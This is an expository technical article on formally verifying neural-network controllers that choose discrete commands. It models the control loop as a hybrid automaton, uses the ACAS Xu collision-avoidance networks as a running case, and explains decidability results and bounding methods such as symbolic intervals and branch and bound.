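# Verifying neural-network controllers that choose discrete commands: hybrid automata, reachability and the growth of modes

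## What are the control loop, the hybrid automaton and the reachable set?

A neural-network controller measures a physical system, passes the measurements through a trained network and uses the output to steer the system. Some controllers output a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, while others pick one command from a short list, such as "turn left at 3 degrees per second", which the system follows until the controller picks again. Verifying such a controller means proving that the system never enters a dangerous state from any starting situation within a stated range. Testing alone cannot prove this, because each test covers only one of infinitely many starting situations. Safety requirements are especially strict in aviation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that catastrophic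 failures have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight.

### The sampled control loop

The controller and the physical system it steers, called the plant, form a closed loop. The plant's state *s* is a list of numbers, such as positions, headings and speeds. It changes continuously according to a differential equation *s′ = f(t, s, u)*, where *u* is the current command.

The controller, by contrast, samples the state only at times 0, *T*, 2*T* and so on. Each time, it runs the network and selects a command from a finite set. The command then stays constant for one control period of length *T*, which is called a zero-order hold. In Clavière and colleagues' model, the computation may take up to a full period, so a command based on the measurement at time *jT* takes effect only at time (*j*+1)*T*. Other models omit this delay. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression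 of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assume that the aircraft obeys each command exactly and immediately.

Because the command is constant within each period, the differential equation has exactly one solution from any given state if *f* satisfies a mild smoothness condition. The solutions for successive periods join end to end, so one starting state and one initial command produce one trajectory, which a simulation can follow. The difficulty is following a continuum of starting states at once.

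### The network and its scores

The networks are mostly feedforward ReLU networks, which consist of layers of nodes and pass numbers in one direction only. Each node in a hidden layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step, max(0, *x*), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer omits it.

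Clavière and colleagues give an example network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. For the inputs 1 and 2, the first hidden node computes −1·1 + 4·2 + 5 = 12. The second computes 3·1 − 8·2 + 6 = −7, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is −0.5·12 + 1·0 + 2 = −4. As long as the same nodes stay at zero, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The formula changes whenever a node switches between zero and a positive value, so a network with hundreds of nodes can have an enormous number of formulas.

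The network outputs one score per command, and a final step outside the network selects the command with the best score. The designers choose before training whether the best score is the smallest or the largest.

### The hybrid automaton

A hybrid system changes continuously and also switches between discrete behaviours. Its standard mathematical model is the hybrid automaton. The textbook example is a thermostat. The version below, with the temperature *x* in degrees Celsius, comes from *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023), which takes it from a 1995 paper by Rajeev Alur and colleagues.

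| Part | Meaning | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous variables | Quantities that change smoothly | The temperature *x* |
| Modes | The discrete states | Heater on, heater off |
| Flows | One differential equation per mode | On: *x′ = K(ρ − x)*. Off: *x′ = −Kx* |
| Invariants | Conditions for staying in a mode | On: *x* ≤ 23. Off: *x* ≥ 17 |
| Guards | Conditions that permit a jump | On to off: *x* ≥ 22. Off to on: *x* ≤ 18 |
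| Resets | Changes to the variables at a jump | None: *x* keeps its value |
| Initial states | Where a run may begin | Heater on, *x* between 19.5 and 20.5 |

*K* is the rate at which the room exchanges heat, and *ρ* is the temperature toward which the heater drives the room. With the heater off, the temperature decays as *x(t) = x(0)e^(−Kt)*, so a room at 22 degrees cools to 18 in time ln(22/18)/*K*, or about 0.2/*K*. The thermostat needs no reset because switching the heater does not change the temperature at that instant. A model with a timer would need a reset to set the timer back to zero at each jump.

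A guard permits a jump but does not force it. While the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees, the heater may switch off at any moment, and only the invariant forces it to do so by 23. One starting temperature can therefore lead to many different runs, and a safety proof has to cover all of them. A sampled neural controller can switch only when its clock ticks, but its guards are far more complicated than a single threshold because the network's scores determine them. Its mode is the current command plus any memory the controller keeps.

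### Reachable sets and sound answers

The reachable set contains every state that the system can enter from a given set of initial states. Clavière and colleagues define the reachable set at an instant *t* as all the states that trajectories from the initial set can occupy at time *t*, and the reachable set over an interval as the union of these sets for every instant in the interval. If *R* is the reachable set up to some time horizon and *E* is the set of dangerous states, the system is safe up to that horizon exactly when *R* and *E* have no state in common.

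In general, no algorithm can compute *R* exactly. Jiang cites a 1998 result showing this for hybrid automata, and Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable for a plant with non-linear dynamics, whatever the controller. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of *R* and possibly other states. They build it from shapes that are easy to compute with, such as boxes, but a box around a thin, slanted set also includes points outside that set. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every reachable state.

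Suppose the thermostat's heater is strong enough to push the room past 23 degrees if nothing stops it. The reachable temperatures then run from 17 to 23, and suppose a sound tool computes the looser range from 16.5 to 23.5. If the danger begins at 24 degrees, the computed range stays below it, so the real range does too and the system is safe. If the danger begins at 23.2, the computed range overlaps the dangerous temperatures, although the room never gets that warm. If the danger begins at 22.5, there is an overlap again, but this time the room can get that warm. The overlap alone doesn't show whether any of the dangerous temperatures are reachable or whether the approximation added them, so in both of these cases the only justified verdict is "unknown".

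Showing that a failure is real requires a concrete run, which is a trajectory that starts from one initial state, follows the true dynamics and the true network, and ends in a dangerous state. Searching for such runs is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification, because it is good at finding bugs but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

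### The running case: ACAS Xu

Most of the published work tests its methods on one system. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the version that verifiers study advises its own aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Once per second it issues one of five advisories:

- clear of conflict, which verifiers usually model as flying straight on
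- weak left or weak right, a turn at 1.5 degrees per second
- strong left or strong right, a turn at 3 degrees per second.

Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them as a table of scores. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A grid over these inputs has 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in all. These take up more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned out a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Older certified avionics hardware cannot hold that much, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a representation would have to stay under 120 MB.

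They first trained a single large network to reproduce the table. It needed only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders within its one second. So they divided the table by its last two inputs, the previous advisory (five values) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine intervals), and trained a small network for each of the 45 parts. Only one network runs for each state, and together they need less than 3 MB. The networks that verifiers analyse have six hidden layers of 50 nodes each, 300 ReLU nodes in all. In Julian and colleagues' description, the system chooses the advisory with the highest score, whereas in *Reluplex* (2017), an early paper on verifying these networks, and in Clavière and colleagues' work, it chooses the one with the lowest.

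The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, which Bak and Tran define as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, Julian and colleagues found that the final networks had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. This is good evidence that the compression did little harm on average. The rate is still one near collision in about 6,900 encounters, and Bak and Tran point out that such figures don't show whether the noise or the system itself caused them.

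Two aircraft approaching head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second close at 1,300 feet per second, so the intruder can cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in under 0.8 seconds. An analysis that checks the aircraft's states only once per second could miss the collision. Clavière and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of ACAS Xu that examined only separate instants, so they also compute the states at all times in between.

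ACAS Xu has developed further since these networks appeared. RTCA, the American body that writes aviation equipment standards, published the ACAS Xu standard DO-386 in December 2020, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued a matching standard, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), the same month. The standard covers climbing and descending manoeuvres as well as turns, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) projected that a revision with logic for the airspace around airports would follow in June 2026. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) links DO-386 to TSO-C211a, an order on detect-and-avoid equipment that the US Federal Aviation Administration signed in February 2026.

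The 45 networks, however, compress an early prototype that issues only turn commands. A proof or counterexample for them does not carry over to equipment built to the published standard. They are useful as a shared test case because they are realistic enough to be hard and small enough that several research groups have been able to work on them.

### One evaluation and the whole loop

Much of the early research on these networks examined properties of a single evaluation, which relate the network's inputs to its outputs. *Reluplex* checked ten such properties. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the algorithm proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies. These properties do not cover how the aircraft moves afterwards or what the network will advise a second later.

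A short calculation shows how much that leaves out. It uses the speeds above and assumes that the aircraft detect each other head-on at 8,000 feet, the sensor range in Clavière and colleagues' work, and that the intruder flies straight. A controller that alternates between strong left and strong right every second never advises clear of conflict, so it satisfies the property at every decision. But the aircraft's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees, and after about six seconds it passes the intruder at roughly 110 feet. If the controller holds strong left instead, the aircraft passes at about 690 feet. If that left turn begins one second later, as it would in a loop where each command takes effect one period after the measurement, the distance shrinks to about 485 feet, and the encounter counts as a near mid-air collision.

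A network can also violate a property without bringing the aircraft any closer to a collision. Another property in *Reluplex* requires that clear of conflict never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The algorithm found violations in 35 networks. *Reluplex* judges this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory and may keep up an unnecessary turn even when the intruder is far away.

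## How does a network that picks commands turn a control loop into a hybrid automaton?

A hybrid automaton can represent the sampled loop with one mode per command. In the mode for command *u*, the plant state follows *s′ = f(t, s, u)* with *u* held fixed.

ACAS Xu gets five modes. Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft keep their speeds and that the intruder flies straight. Put the ownship at the origin with the *y*-axis along its heading, and let *x* and *y* be the intruder's position and *ψ* its relative heading, measured counterclockwise. The flow is then:

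- *x′ = −v_int sin ψ + u·y*
- *y′ = v_int cos ψ − v_own − u·x*
- *ψ′ = −u*

Here *u* is the turn rate in radians per second, positive to the left. "Clear of conflict" sets *u* to zero, and "strong left" sets it to about 0.052. At that rate, the ownship's turn alone makes an intruder 8,000 feet ahead appear to move right at about 420 feet per second.

A clock makes the automaton select a command once every control period *T*. The clock is an extra continuous variable *c* with *c′ = 1* in every mode. The invariant *c ≤ T* prevents the automaton from going longer than *T* without a jump, every guard requires *c = T*, and every jump resets *c* to zero. If the network repeats its command, the automaton jumps back to the same mode.

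The network supplies the rest of the guard. The jump into mode *i* is open when command *i* has the highest score at the current state. Unless scores tie, exactly one jump is open at each tick. This automaton has a single run from each initial state and mode, whereas the thermostat's overlapping guards allowed many runs from one temperature.

Jiang built such a loop from the opposite direction, by deleting the guards and invariants from the thermostat automaton and training a network to choose between the two flows at each tick. The network made the intended choice in 98.40% of 3,750 test samples and the wrong one in about 60. A verifier therefore has to analyse the trained network's own guards, which can differ from the thresholds its designer intended. Jiang also simulated the loop with periods of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The longest period made the thermostat unsafe because the controller received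 the temperature reading too late.

### A point on a line

A much smaller system shows all the parts. A point on a line moves right or left at speed 1. The network has one input, the position *x*, and two hidden ReLU nodes. It outputs their values unchanged as scores, max(0, *x*) for "right" and max(0, 1 − *x*) for "left". The controller picks the command with the smaller score, or left if the scores are equal.

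If *x* is zero or negative, right scores 0 and left scores at least 1, so the network picks right. If *x* is 1 or more, left scores 0 and right scores at least 1, so it picks left. Between 0 and 1, right scores *x* and left scores 1 − *x*, so the network picks right when *x* < 1 − *x*, or *x* < 0.5. The network therefore switches commands at *x* = 0.5, where the tie rule picks left.

| Part | Any network that picks commands | The point on a line |
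|---|---|---|
| Continuous variables | Plant state *s*, clock *c* | Position *x*, clock *c* |
| Modes | One per command | Right, left |
| Flows | *s′ = f(t, s, u)*, *c′ = 1* | Right: *x′ = 1*. Left: *x′ = −1*. Both: *c′ = 1* |
| Invariant | *c ≤ T* | *c ≤ T* |
| Guards | *c = T*, and the command's score beats all others | Into right: *c = T* and *x* < 0.5. Into left: *c = T* and *x* ≥ 0.5 |
| Resets | *c* returns to 0, *s* keeps its value | *c* returns to 0, *x* keeps its value |

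Suppose the control period is 1, commands take effect at once, and the point starts at 0.2. The network picks right, and the point moves to 1.2. The network then picks left, the point returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. The point passes 0.5 partway through each period, but the command doesn't change there because the guards apply only when the clock reaches *T*.

### Decision regions as guards

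In the example, each decision region is a half-line. For a larger ReLU network, each is a finite union of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. The explanation starts with the activation pattern, the record of which hidden nodes are at zero and which are positive for a given input.

Now collect all the inputs that share one pattern. A node in the first hidden layer is positive or zero depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, so each node contributes one linear inequality. Its output is then either zero or that same sum, which makes the sums in the second layer linear in the inputs as well. The argument repeats through every layer. The inputs that share the pattern thus form a polytope, and on it every score has a fixed linear formula, *aᵢ·z + bᵢ* for command *i* and network input *z*. If the lowest score wins, command *i* beats command *j* where

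(*aᵢ − aⱼ*)·*z* + *bᵢ − bⱼ* < 0.

Comparing command *i* with another command adds one more flat boundary. With five commands, four such inequalities define the part of the polytope where the network picks command *i*. There are finitely many activation patterns, so the whole decision region for command *i* is a finite union of these parts. It can have dents and holes, or consist of separate pieces.

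The 300 ReLU nodes of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable activation patterns, but most of them match no input. The network has five inputs, so each of the 50 nodes in its first hidden layer makes one flat cut through a five-dimensional space. Fifty such cuts produce at most about 2.4 million pieces, so at most that many of the layer's 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns can occur.

García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, counted the regions in randomly generated networks and found no general correlation between a network's size and its number of regions. One network with five layers of at most seven nodes had 12,787 regions, compared with a theoretical bound of 268 million, and computing them took 138 seconds. Another network with the same number of layers and maximum width had only 10 regions, compared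 with a bound of 8.4 million.

The same cuts can be arranged as a decision tree. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) split the input space on the sign of a hidden node wherever both signs still occur. Once every node's sign is fixed, they split on which of two scores is larger, and stop when only one command can be chosen. They skip branches that no input can reach, and prove that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The tree always chooses the same command as the network, so a proof for one holds for the other. Verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree for MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and up to twice as fast for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole.

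Trees that engineers train directly are usually simpler, because each test compares one variable with a constant, such as *x* ≤ 3, and so cuts a box into two boxes. A neural network's boundaries are generally slanted and cut a box into pieces that are not boxes. *VESPA* (2026), a method for verifying and repairing controllers, gives this as a particular reason why neural controllers are harder to verify than trees. Instead of writing out the guards, a verifier can determine only which commands the network could choose somewhere in a given set of states, as *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) does.

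All these faces are flat in the space of network inputs, but the plant may move in a different space. The ACAS Xu flow above uses the Cartesian coordinates *x* and *y*, which a pre-processing step converts into the network's inputs, the distance *ρ* = √(*x*² + *y*²) and the angle *θ* to the intruder. The guard in state space therefore consists of all states that this step maps into the decision region. A face at *ρ* = 4,000 feet becomes a circle around the ownship, a face at constant *θ* becomes a ray, and a slanted face such as *ρ = a + bθ* becomes part of a spiral.

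Describing the plant in polar coordinates would keep the guards flat but add a nonlinear term to the flow, because the equation for *θ′* would contain a division by *ρ*. Pre-processing also normalises the inputs, but flat faces stay flat when variables are shifted and rescaled.

### The previous command as memory

The network for the point on a line takes only the position as input. In ACAS Xu, the controller uses the previous advisory to choose its next network, so two encounters with the same positions, headings and speeds can lead to different advisories. Because the continuous state alone doesn't determine what happens next, the mode has to include the current command.

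Giving each command its own mode already records the previous command, but the guards can now depend on which mode the system is leaving. For the point on a line, the guard into "right" is the same from either mode. In ACAS Xu, the guard from "weak left" into "strong left" comes from the network for weak left, while the guard from "clear of conflict" into "strong left" comes from a different network. Each of the five modes has five possible successors, including itself, so there are 25 guards. If the intruder also used ACAS Xu, the combined automaton would have to track every pair of modes.

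The 45 networks are also indexed by the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. This time is a measured quantity that follows from their altitudes and vertical speeds, so the controller does not need to remember it. In a model that includes vertical motion, it belongs to the continuous state, so the number of modes stays at five, but each of the 25 guards has nine parts, one for each interval of that time. Clavière and colleagues put both aircraft at the same altitude, which fixes the time at zero and leaves five of the 45 networks in use.

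A controller can also receive its memory as an ordinary input. Jiang's thermostat network takes the temperature and the current mode, with 0 for off and 1 for on. It is meant to switch at the original thresholds of 18 and 22 degrees and leave the heater as it is between them. At 20 degrees the correct output depends on the current mode, so no function of the temperature alone could implement this behaviour.

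### Ties and delayed commands

If every guard requires its command to score strictly better than the others, no guard covers the states where two commands tie for best. The automaton would get stuck in those states, with its clock at *T* and no jump enabled. The controller doesn't get stuck, because its software breaks ties with a fixed rule, such as taking the first command in the list. Chang and colleagues require the network and the tree to share this rule, because otherwise they could choose different commands on the boundary.

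A verifier can reproduce the rule exactly, or it can allow both commands wherever they tie. The second option adds runs that the real controller never produces, but it is still sound because it keeps every real run. It also lets the verifier use closed sets, which include their boundaries.

Ties usually occur only on a thin surface, but they can fill a whole region. If the score for left in the example were max(0, −1 − *x*), both scores would be zero for every *x* from −1 to 0, and the tie rule would determine the command throughout that interval.

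The one-period delay in Clavière and colleagues' model complicates the automaton, because each jump depends on the plant's state one period earlier, while a guard can refer only to the present state. One remedy is to define each mode by both the command in force and the pending command that will follow it. At each tick, the pending command comes into force, and the network for that command uses the current state to select the next pending command. ACAS Xu then has up to 25 modes instead of five. Clavière and colleagues avoid the larger automaton by processing each period as a unit, from the measurement at its start to the new command at its end.

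The delay changes the behaviour of even the simplest system. Suppose the point starts at 0.2 again, with right in force and a period of 1. After one period it is at 1.2, where the network picks left, but it keeps moving right until it reaches 2.2. On the way back, it is at 0.2 when the network picks right, and it continues to −0.8 before it turns. The point now swings between −0.8 and 2.2, a range three times as wide as the one from 0.2 to 1.2 that it covered without the delay.

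### Commands, activation patterns and Verisig's modes

The word "mode" has three meanings in the literature. In the automaton above, a mode is a command together with any memory, and it determines how the plant moves.

Other work treats the activation patterns as modes. García Soto and Prabhakar study a plant that follows *x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*), where the network produces a continuous output *u*. On the polytope of pattern *i*, the output is *Cᵢx + dᵢ*, so the loop follows *x*(*k*+1) = (*A + BCᵢ*)*x*(*k*) + *Bdᵢ*. Each pattern gives the plant its own law of motion, so it makes sense to treat patterns as modes. If the network picks from a list, the patterns don't correspond to different motions. The point on a line has two commands, but three patterns occur, for *x* below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. The point moves right throughout the leftmost pattern and in half of the middle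 one, where both commands occur.

Verisig, a verification tool, goes further and translates the network itself into a hybrid automaton. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, describe the method for networks that use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, such as the sigmoid *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*. The derivative of the sigmoid is *σ(1 − σ)*. If *g(t) = σ(tx)* for a fixed *x*, then

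*g′ = x·g·(1 − g)*, with *g(0) = 0.5* and *g(1) = σ(x)*.

A hybrid-systems tool can therefore evaluate a node by starting a variable at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of time. Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which all its nodes evolve together, and the weighted sums between layers become resets. One more mode prepares the inputs and another holds the output, so a network with two layers becomes an automaton with three modes. The "time" in these modes is used only for the calculation, and physical time does not advance until the network has finished.

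In one of Verisig's test cases, a quadrotor's controller chooses among eight actions using a network with two hidden layers and an output layer. The translation gives this network four modes, regardless of how many actions it can choose from. Ivanov and colleagues later replaced the differential equations with polynomials that have guaranteed error bounds, which made the method about ten times more scalable without loss of precision. The layers still become modes in that version, but those modes have no continuous dynamics.

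### What can be decided

An algorithm can always decide whether a single evaluation of a ReLU network can take an input from one polytope to an output in another. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For sigmoid networks, Ivanov and colleagues prove that the question is decidable with one hidden layer under mild conditions, but their proof for deeper networks depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

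Reachability is undecidable for non-linear plants, and closing the loop with a neural network makes it undecidable even for a simple plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using a plant that only takes the network's output as its new state.

The proof makes the loop imitate a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer whose program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann use the current line number *p* and the two counters as the state. For each line *ℓ*, a few ReLU nodes detect whether the program has reached it:

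*h* = max(0, *p − ℓ* + 1), and then *a* = max(0, *h* − 2·max(0, *h* − 1)).

For line 4, *a* is 0 when *p* is 3, 1 when *p* is 4 and 0 when *p* is 5 or more. Further nodes carry out the line's instruction when *a* is 1 and leave the state unchanged when it is 0. One pass through the network executes one step of the program, so the loop reaches the line "stop" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that solved reachability would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Reachability is undecidable even for a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, starting from a single state. One hidden layer is also enough if it is wide and the network has more inputs and outputs.

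That network outputs arbitrary numbers rather than commands from a list, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the controllers discussed here, but a small change extends it to them. Each instruction changes the line number and the counters by one of finitely many fixed amounts, which can serve as the commands if the plant follows *s′ = u* and the control period is 1. ReLU nodes can recognise the current line as before, and max(0, 1 − *n*) is 1 when a counter *n* is zero and 0 when it is a larger whole number. The network can therefore give the correct command the best score at every step. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, had already proved a matching result for decision trees, which also choose from a finite list. They also show that limiting the number of control periods makes the problem decidable for very simple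 dynamics, though it is PSPACE-complete and so generally believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

Semi-decidability lies between these cases. A problem is semi-decidable if some procedure always confirms a "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Schilling and Zimmermann prove that whether a system can reach a bad state is semi-decidable for plants whose behaviour can be described by finite automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits. One example is a plant with several modes, a linear map in each, and flat guards, exactly one of which is open at a time. The procedure checks whether the system can reach a bad state in zero steps, then one, then two, so it eventually detects any unsafe system but may never stop on a safe one. ACAS Xu falls outside this class because its flow contains sines and cosines and its pre-processing uses a square root.

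Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular system may still be provably safe for all time. The point on a line has a short proof if commands take effect at once and the period is 1. Suppose the point is between −0.5 and 1.5 at a decision. If it is below 0.5, it moves right and stays below 1.5. Otherwise it moves left and stays at or above −0.5. It therefore never leaves this range. For realistic systems, *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes a method called VerSAILLE that takes a set of permitted actions with an existing safety proof and derives a requirement on the network alone. Any network that meets this requirement is safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

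Without an argument of this kind, a proof covers only the steps that the verifier has examined. Earlier researchers had proved decision trees for CartPole correct for the first 10 steps. *VESPA* confirms that result and finds concrete unsafe states at later steps. A finite horizon is less of a restriction for ACAS Xu, because an encounter ends when the aircraft have passed each other. Clavière and colleagues stop following an encounter once the intruder is more than 8,000 feet away, and they allow 20 seconds (20 control periods) for this.

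## How does a verifier find which commands are possible from a set of states?

In every control period, a verifier tracks a collection of symbolic states, each consisting of a set of plant states and one mode. For each symbolic state, it has to list every command that the network could choose somewhere in the set. If the list omits one of these commands, the analysis misses real trajectories and the proof is unsound. An extra command leaves the proof sound but makes the verifier follow a manoeuvre that never happens.

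These extra commands, called spurious commands, come from loose bounds on the scores. A loose set of states also includes states that the system never reaches, and the network may choose some commands only at those states. Even a perfect analysis of the network cannot remove those commands.

Clavière and colleagues use boxes as their sets. In one of their symbolic states for ACAS Xu, the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and up to 20 feet to the left, flying toward the ownship, and the current advisory is "clear of conflict". The verifier selects the network for this advisory and bounds its inputs over the box. It then bounds the five scores and lists the advisories that could have the lowest score.

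The methods differ mainly in how they treat unstable nodes. A ReLU node is unstable on a set if its input is negative for some states and positive for others. Other nodes are easy to analyse because, throughout the set, they either output zero or pass their input on unchanged.

| Method | Treatment of an unstable node | Exact? | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Keeps only the lowest and highest output | No | The number of boxes after splitting |
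| Symbolic intervals | Replaces a formula with constants | No | The number of boxes, usually far fewer |
| Linear relaxation | Encloses the node between two lines | No, but splitting narrows the gap | The number of boxes, which rises steeply with the number of inputs |
| Star sets with enumeration | Cuts the set where the node's input is zero | Yes, apart from rounding | The number of unstable nodes |

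### Intervals and symbolic intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Adding the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 5 gives 4 to 7, and a ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. One pass through the network gives a range for every score and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the tool ReluVal, gives an example with two inputs, *x* from 4 to 6 and *y* from 1 to 5. One hidden node computes 2*x* + 3*y*, another computes *x* + *y*, and the output is the first minus the second. The hidden nodes have the ranges 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, so interval arithmetic gives an output between 0 and 22. An output of 22 is impossible because it would require *x* = 6 and *y* = 5 at one node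 and *x* = 4 and *y* = 1 at the other. Interval arithmetic allows it because it treats the two nodes as independent although they share inputs, which is known as the dependency problem.

ReluVal reduces the problem by passing linear formulas through the network, one for each node's lower bound and one for its upper bound. In the example, it subtracts *x* + *y* from 2*x* + 3*y* and obtains *x* + 2*y*, which gives the correct range of 6 to 16. But a single linear formula can't describe the output of an unstable node. If the node's input is *x* − 5, ReluVal replaces the formula with the constant range 0 to 1, so later calculations don't account for how the node's output depends on *x*.

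Splitting the input box tightens the bounds further. In the example, cutting the range of *y* at 3 improves even the plain interval result from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. ReluVal's developers prove that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the number of pieces along each input, so enough splitting makes the bounds as tight as desired. But halving a box along all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes, so ReluVal splits one input at a time, choosing the one with the largest estimated influence on the output.

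In tests by ReluVal's developers, symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of splitting by up to 49% compared with plain intervals and cut the running time by 99.99%. Running time fell much more than depth because each additional level of splitting can double the number of boxes. ReluVal checked one ACAS Xu property in 442 seconds, compared with 13,920 seconds for Reluplex. On another property it was barely faster, taking 117,243 seconds compared with 123,420.

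### Comparing scores by their difference

Even exact ranges for the individual scores can produce spurious commands. Suppose the network picks the command with the smaller score, and score 1 is *x* and score 2 is *x* + 1, with *x* between 0 and 2. Score 2 is always 1 more than score 1, so the network always picks command 1. But the scores' ranges, 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, overlap, so a verifier that compares only the ranges also includes command 2, which is spurious. It is comparing scores from different states, such as score 1 at *x* = 2 and score 2 at *x* = 0.

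This error can occur in Clavière and colleagues' analysis, which bounds the scores with ReluVal and then applies interval arithmetic to the resulting ranges to find the lowest score.

Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the difference between two scores is also a weighted sum of those outputs. The verifier can therefore add the differences to the network as its final layer and bound them directly. If score *i* minus score *j* is positive throughout the set, command *j* always beats command *i*, and the verifier can drop command *i*.

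With three or more commands, a spurious command may have no single rival that beats it everywhere. Suppose the lowest score wins, and commands 1, 2 and 3 score *x*, −*x* and 0.5, with *x* between −1 and 1. Command 3 never wins, because either *x* or −*x* is always zero or less. But the score differences 0.5 − *x* and 0.5 + *x* can each fall to −0.5, so neither command 1 nor command 2 is enough by itself to rule out command 3 over the whole range. If the verifier splits the range at zero, command 1 beats command 3 on the negative half and command 2 beats it on the positive half.

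### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation preserves part of an unstable node's dependence on the inputs, which constant bounds discard. Suppose the node's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. Its output max(0, *z*) then lies below the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) and above the line *αz*, for any slope *α* from 0 to 1. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) used two parallel lines of this kind and found that they cut on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did. Tighter bounds matter most in early layers, because errors can grow exponentially as they propagate to the output.

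A small network shows the calculation. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and three hidden nodes:

- *g* = max(0, *x* + 1)
- *h* = max(0, *x*)
- *k* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

Score 1 is *g* + *k*, score 2 is *g* + *h* + 0.2, and the controller chooses the command with the smaller score. Score 2 minus score 1 is *h* − *k* + 0.2, because *g* cancels. If the difference is positive for every *x*, command 2 is spurious.

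With constant bounds, *h* is at least 0 and *k* is at most 0.5, so the difference is at least −0.3 and the check is inconclusive. Linear relaxation replaces *h* with its lower line *αx* and *k* with its upper line 0.25(*x* + 1). The difference is then at least −0.05 + (*α* − 0.25)*x*. The best choice, *α* = 0.25, raises the bound to −0.05, but the check is still inconclusive.

The verifier then splits the range at zero. On the negative half, *h* and *k* are both zero, so the difference is exactly 0.2. On the positive half, *h* equals *x*, and the new upper line for *k* is 0.5*x*, so the difference is at least 0.2 + 0.5*x*. The difference is therefore positive on both halves, which proves that the network never picks command 2.

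This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN applies it to much larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers can use the tool for control problems. It starts from the quantity to be bounded, such as a score difference, and works backward through the network, replacing each unstable node with whichever line keeps the bound valid. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. Working backward usually gives tighter bounds than working forward, because a forward pass relaxes each layer independently and the errors accumulate (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*). Shen and Chou use such bounds for controllers with continuous outputs.

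The full procedure has three stages:

1. A gradient-based search looks for an input that violates the claim.
2. If it finds none, the tool computes bounds once for the whole box.
3. If these are inconclusive, the tool splits the box repeatedly, discards every piece on which the claim holds, and keeps searching for violations in the rest.

The tool splits either the longest side of a box or the side along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

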